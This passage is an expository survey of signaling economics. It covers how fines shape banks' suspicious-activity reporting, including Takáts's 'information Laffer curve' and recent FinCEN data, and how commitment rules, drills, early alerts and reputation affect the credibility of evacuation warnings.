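In an invented example, 1% of transactions are laundering and the precision is 0.9, so the probability of laundering is 8.3% after a threat signal and 0.11% after a quiet one. Monitoring costs $10, a report costs $100, proving a case recovers $120,000, and k is $10,000. If the bank reports only after threat signals, the government's effort is 50% for a reported transaction and about 0.67% (called I₀) for an unreported one.

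### The range of fines that works

A fine has to prevent two things. The first is that the bank stops monitoring. That would save it the cost of monitoring and of reporting after threat signals, which comes to $20.80 per transaction on average. But it would then risk a fine for all laundering, instead of only for the tenth of it that its signal misses. Let y_t again be the overall chance of a threat signal. The bank monitors if:

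F ≥ (y_t·c + m) ÷ (πτ·I₀) = $344,000

The second is that the bank reports everything. After a quiet signal, silence costs it an average of γ_n·I₀·F in fines, and a report costs c. The bank stays silent if:

F ≤ c ÷ (γ_n·I₀) = $13.3 million

Fines between these limits produce selective reports. The limits are high because the government hardly ever looks into a transaction that nobody has reported. A suitable fine exists only if the lower limit is no higher than the upper one. I₀ cancels out of that comparison, and what remains is:

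m ≤ (1 − π)(2τ − 1)c ÷ (1 − τ)

Takáts writes the condition as m ≤ (1 − α)(2δ − 1)c ÷ (1 − δ), where α is the prior and δ is the precision. In the example, monitoring must cost no more than $792. If monitoring is too expensive compared with reporting, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report every transaction.

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering proved | Society's net gain per transaction |
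|---|---|---|---|
| Below $38,500 | Doesn't monitor or report | 6% | $36 |
| $344,000 to $13.3 million | Reports after threat signals only | 45% | $250 |
| Above $13.3 million | Monitors and reports everything | 6% | −$74 |

The last column compares each outcome with no enforcement. It leaves out the fines, which only move money from the bank to the government.

Excessive fines are worse than no fines. Whether the bank reports everything or nothing, the government can't tell which transactions to investigate and proves 6% of cases. But when the bank reports everything, it also spends $110 per transaction on monitoring and reporting. Takáts calls the rise and fall in prosecutions as fines increase an "information Laffer curve", after the curve in which higher tax rates first raise revenue and then reduce it.

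For fines between $38,500 and $344,000, no equilibrium exists in which both sides stick to one definite plan. Suppose the fine is $100,000. If the bank doesn't monitor, the government investigates every transaction with an effort of 6%, and the risk of a fine makes monitoring worthwhile. Once the bank monitors, the government cuts its effort on unreported transactions to 0.67%, and the risk of a fine becomes too low to justify monitoring.

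The bank's incentive to report is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government finds what the bank left out. If laundering becomes more harmful, the government investigates more, so the fine should fall. If the amount recovered in the example rose by half, to $180,000, the upper limit on the fine would drop from $13.3 million to $8.8 million. A $10 million fine, which used to produce selective reports, would then make the bank report everything. Takáts therefore thinks the tougher fines that followed the USA Patriot Act of 2001 were a mistake, though an intuitive one.

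### Lower fines and reporting fees

Takáts's simplest remedy is to reduce the fines until they fall within the range that works. A gentler version is a "safe harbour", under which supervisors promise a bank with a good reporting record that they won't fine it for a certain period.

When no fine works, Takáts recommends charging banks for each report. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $1. A fine can then produce selective reports only if monitoring costs no more than $7.92, but it costs $10. A fee of 27 cents per report would be just enough to make a fine work again, and a larger fee would leave more room for error in setting the fine. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee only has to make each additional report more expensive. Takáts also defends the fee as a charge for the harm done by needless reports, since each one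 makes all the others less informative and the bank that files it doesn't bear that loss.

A reporting fee works like a higher order cost in the Evacuation Game, but the case for lower penalties is different for a mayor. The bank in the model doesn't care whether anyone catches the launderer and wouldn't look without a fine, so the best fine is a moderate one. A mayor already wants residents to escape a storm, so he has a reason to warn them even without a penalty. In the running example, a blame cost is useful only for ruling out the silent equilibrium, and any increase beyond the amount needed for that reduces compliance.

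A mayor also can't hide a missed storm, whereas the bank is fined for failing to report only if the government investigates. The government both receives the bank's reports and sets the fine, but the residents who receive the mayor's warnings have no say in how heavily voters or courts punish the mayor.

Takáts expects the same problem wherever the law punishes omissions and an unnecessary warning harms no one in particular. A manufacturer can be sued for leaving a danger off a label but not for listing trivial ones, which helps to explain why customers stop reading labels. Auditors may also start to flag too much if the penalties for missing something grow. The average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, though that trend has many possible causes.

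### The American record up to 2004

Takáts compared trends in fines, reports and prosecutions. Fines and restitution payments for money laundering of all kinds rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to report began at $0.1 million in 2002 and reached $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004.

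Federal prosecutions for money laundering nevertheless peaked in 1999 and then declined. Estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed at around 8% of American GDP, so a drop in laundering doesn't seem to explain the decline. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious", a practice officials call defensive filing.

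These trends fit the model, which is all Takáts claims. They are national totals over a few years, with no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines. Prosecutions started to fall three years before FinCEN issued its first fine for a missed report, although other penalties were already rising. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities. The 2005 complaint is more direct evidence because it describes banks filing reports for their own protection.

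### Italian and Dutch evidence

Italy has better data on how banks respond to pressure from supervisors. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses records from the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports and supervises how banks file them. The paper compares how reporting changed at banks that had an on-site inspection in 2012 or 2013 with how it changed at banks that had none. This difference-in-differences design removes any trend that both groups share.

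After an inspection, banks filed more reports than they otherwise would have. The effect came mainly from inspections that led the authorities to act against the bank, with anything from a letter of reprimand to a financial penalty. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased, and Gara and colleagues conclude that supervision gave the authorities more information without lowering its quality.

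This is good evidence that pressure doesn't always dilute reports, which is consistent with Takáts's model. A bank that inspectors had to correct was probably doing too little before, and in the model a higher penalty makes such a bank's reports more useful. The study doesn't test very large fines separately, because it treats a letter and a fine as the same kind of action. An increase in both kinds of report also doesn't show whether the average report became more or less informative, because that depends on the proportions of the two.

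A second Italian study is less favourable to the banks. In 2009 Italy replaced fixed criteria for suspicious transactions with a risk-based approach, which asks banks to use their own knowledge of the customer. One aim was to reduce needless reports. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (2022), dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues tested whether it did, using Italian reports from 2009 to 2012.

In the model, a bank reports a transaction if the evidence against it passes a bar. A low bar catches more launderers but also more innocent customers. This can weaken deterrence, because someone who is likely to be reported anyway has less to gain from staying honest. Deterrence is strongest when the bar is set where the evidence is equally likely to come from a guilty customer or an innocent one. When launderers are rare, a higher bar than this produces fewer mistakes, even though it lets more launderers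 through, because most mistakes are reports on innocent people.

The study found that needless reports had probably increased and that banks were putting deterrence ahead of accuracy. It also concluded that banks were missing less laundering, but this conclusion comes from the model, since nobody can count undetected laundering. These results don't contradict those of Gara and colleagues, because needless reports can increase across a country while inspections still improve reporting by banks that had neglected it.

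Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?*, found that in most countries the move to a risk-based approach led to more reports of lower quality, because banks feared sanctions for not reporting. In the Netherlands, however, the number of reports fell and their quality improved. They attributed the difference to legal culture, because Dutch supervisors preferred to teach and negotiate, while American ones relied on lawsuits and heavy penalties. They therefore doubted that the United States could simply adopt the lower fines that Takáts recommended.

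The Dutch exception may not have lasted. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since said that the number of unusual transactions banks report "has risen sharply" as they worked harder to comply with the law. Comparing a few countries can't isolate the effect of legal culture, because the countries also differ in other ways. But the later rise within one country suggests that the banks' earlier restraint depended on how strictly they expected the law to be enforced.

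### Defensive filing since 2022

American institutions of all kinds filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports in 2004. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the number at 4.3 million for fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million for 2023, 4.7 million for 2024 and 4.8 million for 2025. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million reports in calendar year 2025, up 7.66% from the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The firm's total for all institutions is only 4.1 million, so its figures and FinCEN's shouldn't be combined in one series.

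The growth alone doesn't show that the reports have lost their value. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in fiscal year 2025, 11.7% began with a report from a financial institution, usually a suspicious activity report. But the main suspect appeared in at least one such report in 88.6% of all the investigations opened that year. Investigators also searched FinCEN's database more than 63.9 million times that year.

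These figures suggest a use for reports that Takáts's model leaves out. In the model, reports only help the government decide whom to investigate, so reporting everyone is worthless. But investigators who already have a suspect can search for a name, and millions of reports on other people don't hinder that search. Defensive filing therefore does less damage to searches for a known suspect than to decisions about whom to investigate. But banks still pay for every report, and the government ends up with files on many innocent customers.

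Regulators have recently tried to reduce defensive filing. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other agencies told banks that they need not report a transaction merely because it is close to $10,000, the amount above which banks must report cash transactions automatically. The agencies also said that banks need not separately review a customer after filing a report, or record their reasons for deciding not to file one. They presented the guidance as a clarification that left the law unchanged. *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs*, by the law firm King & Spalding, connects the guidance with the flood of "defensive" reports.

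If a bank believes it must explain in writing why it didn't report a transaction, staying silent also costs it money. In the example, if a report cost $100 and a written justification cost $60, reporting a harmless transaction would cost the bank only $40 more than leaving it out. The highest fine at which the bank would still report selectively would fall from $13.3 million to $5.3 million. Removing the need for a written justification therefore has the same effect on the bank's choice as a reporting fee, without charging anyone.

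In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) went further and proposed a rule limiting penalties. Once a bank had properly set up an anti-money-laundering programme, its regulators could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it. McGuireWoods' *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that this would formalise FinCEN's existing approach, since its director had already said in 2014 that it penalised "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". The proposal would not change the reporting requirements themselves, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out in *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*.

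In Takáts's model, a single fine has to make banks both monitor transactions and report them selectively. The proposal would separate these two purposes. A bank without a working programme could still expect punishment, which would give it a reason to monitor, but a bank would risk less by missing a single transaction. If supervisors could enforce monitoring directly, the condition on m would no longer apply, and there would always be a fine that led banks to report selectively.

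Banks' response would depend on whether they believe it. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July 2026, and the rules were still proposals in late October. FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million in August for wilful violations. A compliance officer who has read about that fine may well keep filing a report whenever there is any doubt.

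## What changes when the authority binds itself to an issuing rule

So far the mayor has seen the detector's reading before deciding whether to issue an order. Suppose instead that the mayor publishes a rule for issuing orders before any reading arrives and can't depart from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a sender can gain from such a commitment.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor facing a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He must by law report whatever his investigation finds, but he chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. If it always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants. He does better with an investigation that points to guilt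 for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of these 60 defendants and convicts them all, although she knows how he designed the investigation.

The judge is only just willing to convict. If she were any more willing, the prosecutor could get a few more innocent people convicted. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, point out that without the commitment, the prosecutor could say anything he liked after learning the truth, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone.

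### The authority's best rule

Unlike the prosecutor's report, an order costs money, but a sender can commit to costly actions too. *Signaling With Commitment* (2023) studies such games. In the running example, with a precision of 0.8, the authority wants an evacuation after either signal. Its best rule is to issue an order after every threat signal and after as many quiet signals as residents will tolerate.

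The limit comes from the residents' accounts over 100,000 occasions:

- Leaving after a threat signal is worth $2,966 − $1,000 = $1,966 to a resident. There are 20,030 such signals, so the total benefit is $39.4 million.
- Leaving after a quiet signal costs a resident $1,000 − $186 = $814 on balance.
- $39.4 million ÷ $814 is about 48,300, so residents will tolerate orders after 60% of the 79,970 quiet signals.

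The issuing rate is therefore 68%, the same as in the cry-wolf equilibrium, but now everyone obeys.

| Average per occasion | Cry wolf, no commitment | Authority's best rule | Published selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an order | 68% | 68% | 20% |
| Compliance rate | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of threats for which the receiver is away | 21% | 92% | 80% |
| Authority's gain | $130 | $602 | $570 |
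| Receiver's gain | $0 | $0 | $394 |

At a rate of 68%, residents are indifferent between leaving and staying, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. The authority can avoid relying on this assumption by lowering the rate to 67%. Leaving is then worth $17 more than it costs, and the authority gives up less than $1 per occasion.

An order is equally strong evidence of a threat whether or not the authority commits to an issuing rule. Orders lack credibility in the cry-wolf equilibrium because residents know that the authority would issue more of them if people fully believed it. A binding rule prevents this, so people can safely obey.

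Kamenica and Lin prove that, in games with free messages and finitely many states and actions, commitment helps the sender if and only if the sender's best rule randomises, apart from knife-edge cases. The authority's best rule randomises because it treats identical quiet signals differently. The same pattern holds in the running example, even though orders cost money. If an order cost more than $86, the best rule would issue orders only after threat signals, and the authority would follow that rule without being bound to it.

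A sender who is forbidden to randomise can still benefit from commitment. A prosecutor restricted to all-or-nothing investigations would win 30 convictions instead of none. An authority restricted in the same way would publish the selective rule and gain $570, compared with $130 without a rule.

### Which rule a public body should adopt

A body whose job is to save lives has a case for the 68% rule. Under it, residents are away for 46 of the 50 threats that occur over 100,000 occasions, instead of 40. Nobody is forced to leave, and residents are no worse off than they would be without a warning system. Residents may also not consider some of the harm when they decide whether to go, such as the danger to rescuers, and a public body ought to count it.

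The case for the selective rule is that each of those six extra escapes takes about 8,000 additional evacuations. Each evacuation costs the resident and the authority $1,120 combined, so an extra escape costs about $9 million and averts a loss of $1.5 million. The authority finds this worthwhile only because it ignores most of the residents' costs. It gains $32 per occasion by moving from the selective rule to the 68% rule, while residents lose $394.

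Adding the two players' gains would count the harm to residents twice. If that harm is counted once and everyone's costs are included, the selective rule is worth $370 per occasion, while the 68% rule is $82 worse than no warnings. Under the 68% rule, residents only break even on their evacuations, so the authority's spending on orders and evacuations is a net loss.

The selective rule also leaves more room for error in estimating what it costs residents to leave. If the cost turned out to be $1,100 instead of $1,000, residents would ignore every order issued under the 68% rule. Under the selective rule, they would obey until the cost reached $2,966.

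A lottery over evacuations would also be hard to defend in public. Kamenica and Lin make this point about schools. A school that benefits from committing to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are alike in every relevant way. A mayor would have to explain why she ordered an evacuation after a quiet reading on Monday but not after the same reading on Tuesday.

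A public body should therefore adopt the selective rule unless it has good evidence that residents badly underestimate the harm. The extra orders would be worth issuing only if the loss were about $9 million per resident, six times the figure residents use.

### What makes a rule binding

The authority needs a reason to keep to either rule, because it can always gain $66 by breaking the rule when its signal is quiet and the public is obedient. A reputation for honest orders can provide part of that reason, but there are also more formal ways to bind the authority.

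Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where they think commitment is realistic. In some, the law requires it. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a US Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. In medicine, major journals will consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, so outsiders can compare the trial with the registered plan.

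An authority can bind itself by publishing a trigger level. For example, a town can announce that it will order an evacuation when the river gauge passes five metres. This binds the mayor only if residents can read the gauge or inspect its records afterwards. A promise to issue orders "when the risk is high" would not bind the mayor, because no one could show that the mayor broke it.

A gauge also gives graded readings, so an authority that wanted the 68% rule would not need a lottery. It could set the trigger low enough that residents who knew the reading was only at that level would rather stay, because higher readings would still make orders worth obeying on average. This rule needs almost no randomising but still requires commitment, and Kamenica and Lin construct cases in which commitment is very valuable even though randomising adds very little. Residents should therefore check where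 the trigger is set as well as whether there is one.

#### Automatic issue

A siren wired to the detector removes the mayor's choice, but also the mayor's judgement, which matters when an officer can see that the smoke comes from a barbecue. Restoring full discretion would bring back the temptation to add orders. In the running example, however, the mayor is never tempted to cancel them, so an override that can only silence the siren keeps most of the benefit of human judgement without weakening the rule.

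#### Outside audit

An auditor checking on the authority may only need to count its orders. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study what a sender can achieve when outsiders see how often each message is sent but not what prompted it. Outsiders catch a sender who changes the frequencies, but not one who swaps messages between cases and keeps the frequencies the same.

Whether the sender wants to swap depends on the sender's interests. Lin and Liu imagine a used-car dealer who promises to pass all the good cars and some of the bad ones. He would rather keep the good cars, so he can secretly fail them and pass the same number of bad ones instead. Buyers foresee this and ignore his grades. A school that prefers to place its strongest students has no motive to swap their grades with those of weaker students, so employers can rely on its grades if they know the overall distribution of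 grades.

The authority is in a similar position to the school. If it could issue only a fixed number of orders and everyone obeyed, moving one from a threat signal to a quiet signal would cost it $2,780. Lin and Liu prove that when the receiver has two actions and both sides gain more from the higher action in the higher state, a sender bound only to send each message with the right frequency can do as well as one with full commitment. So a town limited to issuing orders on 20% of occasions would issue them all after threat signals, without anyone having to check the detector.

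An auditor can tell which rule the authority is following by counting its orders, but only over enough occasions. Over 20 occasions, the selective rule produces about 4 orders and the 68% rule about 14, a difference an auditor could easily see. A city that faces one serious storm every three years would need 60 years to collect that record. The number of orders expected under a rule also changes if storms become more common.

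#### Separating the forecaster from the order-giver

A separate forecaster helps if the forecast goes to the public, but not if it goes only to the mayor. Residents who see the reading leave after a threat signal and stay after a quiet one, whatever the mayor orders. This produces the selective outcome without any promise from the mayor, as long as the forecaster has no stake in the evacuation.

Another form of separation is to give the decision to an official with different interests. An official who counts even a tenth of the residents' costs does not want to issue needless orders, and so needs no rule. But if the new official will also be blamed for missed storms, the old problem returns.

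### Experiments with and without commitment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. In the design described in their 2019 working paper, the computer draws one ball from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, while the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

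1. The sender publicly chooses how likely each message is for each colour.
2. The sender sees the ball and can privately change the plan.
3. The message comes from the public plan with a fixed probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and otherwise from the private one.
4. The receiver, who has seen only the public plan, gets the message and guesses.

In the experiment, 384 New York University undergraduates played 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and Fréchette and colleagues analysed the last ten. Senders could send any message in half of the sessions, while in the other half messages were verifiable, so a sender could withhold the colour but not misstate it.

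They measured how informative senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that someone applying Bayes' rule perfectly would make. A value of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they revealed everything.

| Chance that the public plan binds | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message allowed, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any message allowed, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
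| Verifiable messages, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

When senders could say anything, commitment made them more informative, though by only about two thirds of the predicted amount. In the sessions with 80% commitment, senders were tempted to abandon their public plans after seeing the ball. Those plans scored 0.43, but the ones they switched to scored 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this, since they responded strongly to a message of "red" when the public plan always bound the sender, and hardly at all when it did so 20% of the time.

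Part of the shortfall came from senders who acted as if they weren't bound by a rule even when they were. Fréchette and colleagues call these senders commitment blind. Such a sender always says "red" when messages are unrestricted, which persuades nobody, but reveals the colour when messages are verifiable. This helps explain why the scores at full commitment were 0.34 with unrestricted messages and 0.77 with verifiable ones, when theory predicts no difference.

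That gap is a reason for a town to prefer a public gauge to a mayor's promise. A promise helps only if the mayor understands how to use it, whereas gauge readings that nobody can falsify inform residents either way. The experiment still differs from an evacuation, however. Its messages were free, the stakes were $2, and the sender did not care whether the guess was right, while a mayor does care whether residents escape a storm.

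The theory behind the experiment also shows that a rule can work without binding every time. In the urn game, messages can persuade only if the public plan binds at least half the time. In the running example, the threshold is about 40%. Residents will obey if the authority follows a selective rule at least that often, even if it issues an order whatever the signal the rest of the time. They gain more when the rule binds more often, about $329 per occasion if it binds 90% of the time, compared with $394 if it always binds.

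### Drills

An unannounced drill is an order with no threat behind it. People who hear the alarm can't tell whether it is real, so with every drill they should infer a lower probability of a threat from an order. An announced drill doesn't have this effect, because people can tell it apart from a real order. Rigos and colleagues therefore recommend that authorities consider announcing drills and that they always mention the danger when there is one. Their model has no separate move for drills, but an unannounced drill can be treated as an order issued after a quiet signal.

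How much harm drills do depends on how much credibility the authority has to spare. Under the selective rule in the running example, residents would keep obeying until there were about 2.4 drills for every order that followed a threat signal. Under the 68% rule, they would stop obeying unless the authority gave up one of its other needless orders for each drill. A building where real alarms almost never happen could exceed the limit with a few drills a year.

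Drills matter less where people lose little by leaving. An office worker who loses half an hour may be willing to go even if an order doesn't prove there is danger. The objection is stronger for a hospital or a factory, where stopping work is more disruptive.

Rigos and colleagues weigh the loss of credibility against the value of training people and checking procedures. They think an unannounced drill should ideally also offer a further benefit, such as data on how people behave in an evacuation, which engineers can use to design buildings. Announced drills can teach people the exits just as well, but they are a poor way to measure how quickly people react to an alarm they believe is real.

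As a compromise, the authority could announce the month of a drill but not the day. Orders would then be less credible during that month but unaffected in the other eleven. This works only if the authority keeps to the announced month. It must also never falsely announce a drill, or people may mistake a real alarm for practice.

### When receivers fear one another's reactions

Each resident in the Evacuation Game thinks only about the threat. Depositors in a weak bank also have to think about one another, because a bank that could have survived may fail if enough of them withdraw. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, call such an avoidable failure a panic and propose a warning that prevents it.

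In their simplest example, two depositors have the same beliefs about a bank. A good bank survives and a bad bank fails whatever the depositors do, while a medium bank survives only if neither withdraws. Withdrawing at once pays 1. Never withdrawing pays 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. A depositor who waits and then withdraws also gets 1, minus a small delay cost c if the bank fails.

Announcing the bank's true condition at the start doesn't rule out a panic. If both depositors learn that the bank is medium, each may withdraw because they expect the other to. Basak and Zhou suggest that the supervisor instead promise a "timely disaster alert". After a short wait, the supervisor will issue an alert if failure has become inevitable, either because the bank is bad or because someone has already withdrawn from a medium one. If there is no alert, the bank can still survive.

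The argument has two steps:

1. A depositor who waits should withdraw if the alert comes, since the bank is then certain to fail. It makes no sense to wait and then withdraw even without an alert, because withdrawing at once would have been better. Anyone who waits will therefore follow the alert, and both depositors can work this out.
2. Waiting is also better than withdrawing at once. Even if the other depositor withdraws immediately, the bank may be good, with probability p_G, and then waiting pays 2. In every other case it pays at least 1 − c. Waiting is therefore the better choice if c < p_G ÷ (1 − p_G).

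Suppose the bank is good with probability 10%, medium with probability 80% and bad with probability 10%. The cost of delay, c, is 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.11, so both depositors wait. Their average payoff is 1.895, compared with 1 in a panic, and the bank fails only if it is bad.

Basak and Zhou extend the result to a large number of people with private information, who can act at any time. They rely on several assumptions:

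- A short delay costs little. If the bank could collapse the moment the first depositors withdrew, nobody would dare to wait.
- Everyone has some doubt. Each person must think it possible that withdrawing is a mistake and possible that staying is, whatever the others do. Some of this can be relaxed when people have different information.
- The supervisor can see how many people have already withdrawn and includes this in the alert. An alert based only on the bank's original condition might stay silent while a run destroyed the bank, so people would have less reason to wait for it.
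- People choose when to act, and withdrawing is the only choice they can't reverse.
- The supervisor wants only to prevent a failure and commits to the alert in advance.

In a 2022 draft, Basak and Zhou say that the alert remains the best policy even without the last assumption, that the supervisor can commit. A false alert would cause the failure the supervisor wants to avoid, and suppressing a true one wouldn't save the bank. The mayor in the running example, by contrast, gains $66 from a false alarm that everyone obeys.

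Basak and Zhou compare their alert with the stress tests that bank supervisors use to judge whether a bank could withstand a shock. American supervisors announced the procedures for one such test on 10 February 2009 and published the results on 7 May, and several studies credit it with helping to restore confidence in the banks. However, Basak and Zhou warn in the 2022 draft that many real early-warning systems may not account for how people have already reacted.

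## How repeated false alarms change belief

In the Evacuation Game, a false alarm can't damage anyone's trust. Suppose residents know that the detector's precision is 0.8 and that the mayor issues orders only after threat signals. They expect 499 of every 500 orders to be false alarms, so they learn nothing from another one, and the chance of a threat after the next order is still 0.2%. The same holds in the cry-wolf equilibrium, where 23% of residents would obey both the first order and the hundredth.

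For the record to matter, something has to carry over from one occasion to the next. Theorists have used four additions to the game:

- Residents may not know what kind of authority they face, for example whether it is selective.
- They may not know how precise its detector is.
- They may punish a false alarm by ignoring orders for a while, without changing their opinion of the authority.
- They may follow a rule of thumb, such as leaving less readily after each wasted trip.

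### Doubt about the authority's motives

Suppose residents think it equally likely that the authority is selective or that it issues an order on every occasion. The precision is 0.8, leaving costs $1,000, and residents learn after each occasion whether there was a threat.

If there is a threat, a selective authority issues an order 80% of the time and the other kind always does, for an average of 90%. If there is no threat, the figures are 20% and 100%, for an average of 60%. An order therefore multiplies the odds of a threat by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which raises its probability from 0.05% to 0.075%. Residents leave because this is above their threshold of 0.067%.

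If no threat follows an order, residents revise their opinion of the authority. A selective authority gives a false alarm on 20% of safe occasions and the other kind gives one on all of them, so one false alarm lowers the probability that the authority is selective from 50% to 17%. The next order then raises the probability of a threat only to 0.056%, and residents stay at home.

Residents regain all the trust they lost through false alarms if the authority lets one occasion pass without issuing an order. An authority that always issues orders would never do this, so residents know that theirs is selective and will obey its next order.

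The recovery is this sudden only because the alternative type of authority is so extreme. Suppose instead that a careless authority issues orders after every threat signal and after three quarters of quiet signals. On a safe occasion it issues an order 80% of the time, while a selective authority does so 20% of the time. A false alarm then divides the odds that the authority is selective by four, and a safe occasion without an order multiplies them by four. Starting from even odds, residents still obey after one false alarm, but only just, because the avoidable loss is $1,004. After two in a row it falls to $913 and they stay. If a safe occasion then passes without an order, they obey the next one.

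### Doubt about the detector

Residents may be sure that the authority is selective but unsure about its equipment. Suppose they give even odds to a precision of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5, which would make the detector useless. The same events now have different effects:

| What residents see | Odds that the authority is selective, not one that always issues orders | Odds that the detector works, if the authority is selective |
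|---|---|---|
| Order, no threat | Fall to a fifth | Fall to two fifths |
| Order, then a threat | Fall to four fifths | Rise by 60% |
| No order, no threat | Rise to certainty | Rise by 60% |
| No order, then a threat | Rise to certainty | Fall to two fifths |

A correct order slightly lowers residents' confidence that the authority is selective, because an authority that always issues orders never misses a threat. A missed threat raises that confidence because it shows that the authority is willing to stay silent, but it also suggests that the authority's detector is poor.

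The authority's best response to a false alarm therefore depends on what residents doubt. If they doubt its motives, it can publish the detector's reading. Both kinds of authority issue an order after a threat signal, so once residents know the detector gave one, the false alarm no longer counts against the authority. Publishing the reading doesn't help if residents doubt the equipment, because the reading was wrong.

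Doubt about the detector also fades more gradually than doubt about an authority that always issues orders. Residents who start at even odds obey after one false alarm and stay at home after two. Two safe occasions without an order slightly more than offset one false alarm.

### Punishing false alarms

Residents can also respond to a false alarm without thinking any worse of the authority. Suppose everyone knows the authority is the one in the running example. Residents can't see the detector, so they can punish an order only when no threat follows it.

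The punishment must reduce the authority's future gains by at least the $66 it makes from a needless order. If the authority values the next occasion as much as the present one, a 12% chance that residents will ignore any order then is enough, and a public lottery could decide whether they do. The authority then issues orders only after threat signals, and residents obey them except during a punishment.

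Honest false alarms also trigger the punishment. They happen on about 20% of occasions, so the punishment lowers the authority's average gain from $570 to $557. A $66 fine for each false alarm would have the same effect on the authority, but here nobody receives the money. Residents also lose a little because they have no protection during a punishment.

This arrangement is weak because both sides would rather skip the punishment when the time comes. Residents know that the authority probably gave the false alarm in good faith, and they would gain from obeying a selective authority next time. If the authority expects them to relent, the threat won't deter it. Punishment also requires thousands of households to start ignoring the authority at the same time and later to start trusting it again together, which seems unlikely without some organisation.

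### Building trust in order to spend it

An authority that knows residents are judging its record has a reason to behave well for a while. Joel Sobel's 1985 theory of credibility explains how long that reason lasts. In his model, a receiver depends on a sender who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite interests, as when a government relies on a spy who may be a double agent. In each round the sender learns the truth and either reports it or lies, and the receiver acts and then finds out what the truth was. The stakes can differ from round to round.

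The friend tells the truth. The enemy would like to lie, but a single lie reveals it as an enemy, and the receiver will never listen to it again. The enemy therefore builds trust by giving accurate information while the stakes are low, and lies when they are high enough.

A case with two rounds shows how the enemy decides. The truth is 0 or 1, with equal chances. The receiver names a number between them and loses the stake multiplied by the square of the error, which the enemy gains. A receiver who gets no help names 0.5 and loses a quarter of the stake. Suppose the receiver is 80% sure that the sender is a friend:

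- If the second stake is less than 0.8 times the first, the enemy lies at once.
- If the second stake is more than about 2.6 times the first, the enemy tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second.
- In between, the enemy lies in the first round with some probability. A true report then raises the receiver's trust, because an enemy might have lied.

So good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions when a sender has more to gain by betraying trust later. Sobel also concluded, more hopefully, that reputation can support long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An untrustworthy partner has reason to behave like a trustworthy one while the relationship is worth more than a single betrayal.

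#### A mayor with a reputation to protect

The reasoning in Sobel's model also applies to needless orders, though a mayor isn't an enemy and a false alarm doesn't prove bad faith as a lie does in that model. Suppose two occasions remain, and residents think the mayor is equally likely to be bound to a selective rule or to be the tempted mayor of the running example.

On the second and last occasion, the tempted mayor no longer has a reason to protect their reputation, so they issue an order whatever the signal, provided that residents will obey. Residents obey if they think there is more than about a 40% chance that the mayor is selective. On the first occasion, the tempted mayor has to weigh the $66 from a needless order against its effect on the second, when a trusted mayor can expect to gain $623 and a distrusted one $130.

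That difference gives the tempted mayor a strong reason to avoid needless orders on the first occasion. But if residents expected the mayor to issue none, a false alarm would not change their belief about the mayor's type, and the mayor could issue a needless order without losing trust. In equilibrium, the tempted mayor therefore issues orders after about 13% of quiet signals on the first occasion. A false alarm then lowers trust from 50% to 40%, rather than to 17%, and about 90% of residents obey the next order.

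Concern for reputation therefore restrains the mayor, though less than a binding rule would. With no reputation at stake, the same mayor would issue orders after 60% of quiet signals in the cry-wolf equilibrium. On the last occasion, the mayor issues needless orders at the full rate again, so residents have reason to be warier of a mayor who is about to leave office.

### When an agency should downplay or exaggerate

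An agency that sincerely cares about public safety may also distort its warnings to protect its reputation. In *COVID-19*, an interview published in March 2020, Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang (2020) applied their research to the World Health Organization (WHO), which critics had accused of being slow to declare a pandemic. In their model, set out in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a public agency privately receives early information about recurring harmful events and issues warnings to persuade a stakeholder, such as a member state, to take precautions. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is.

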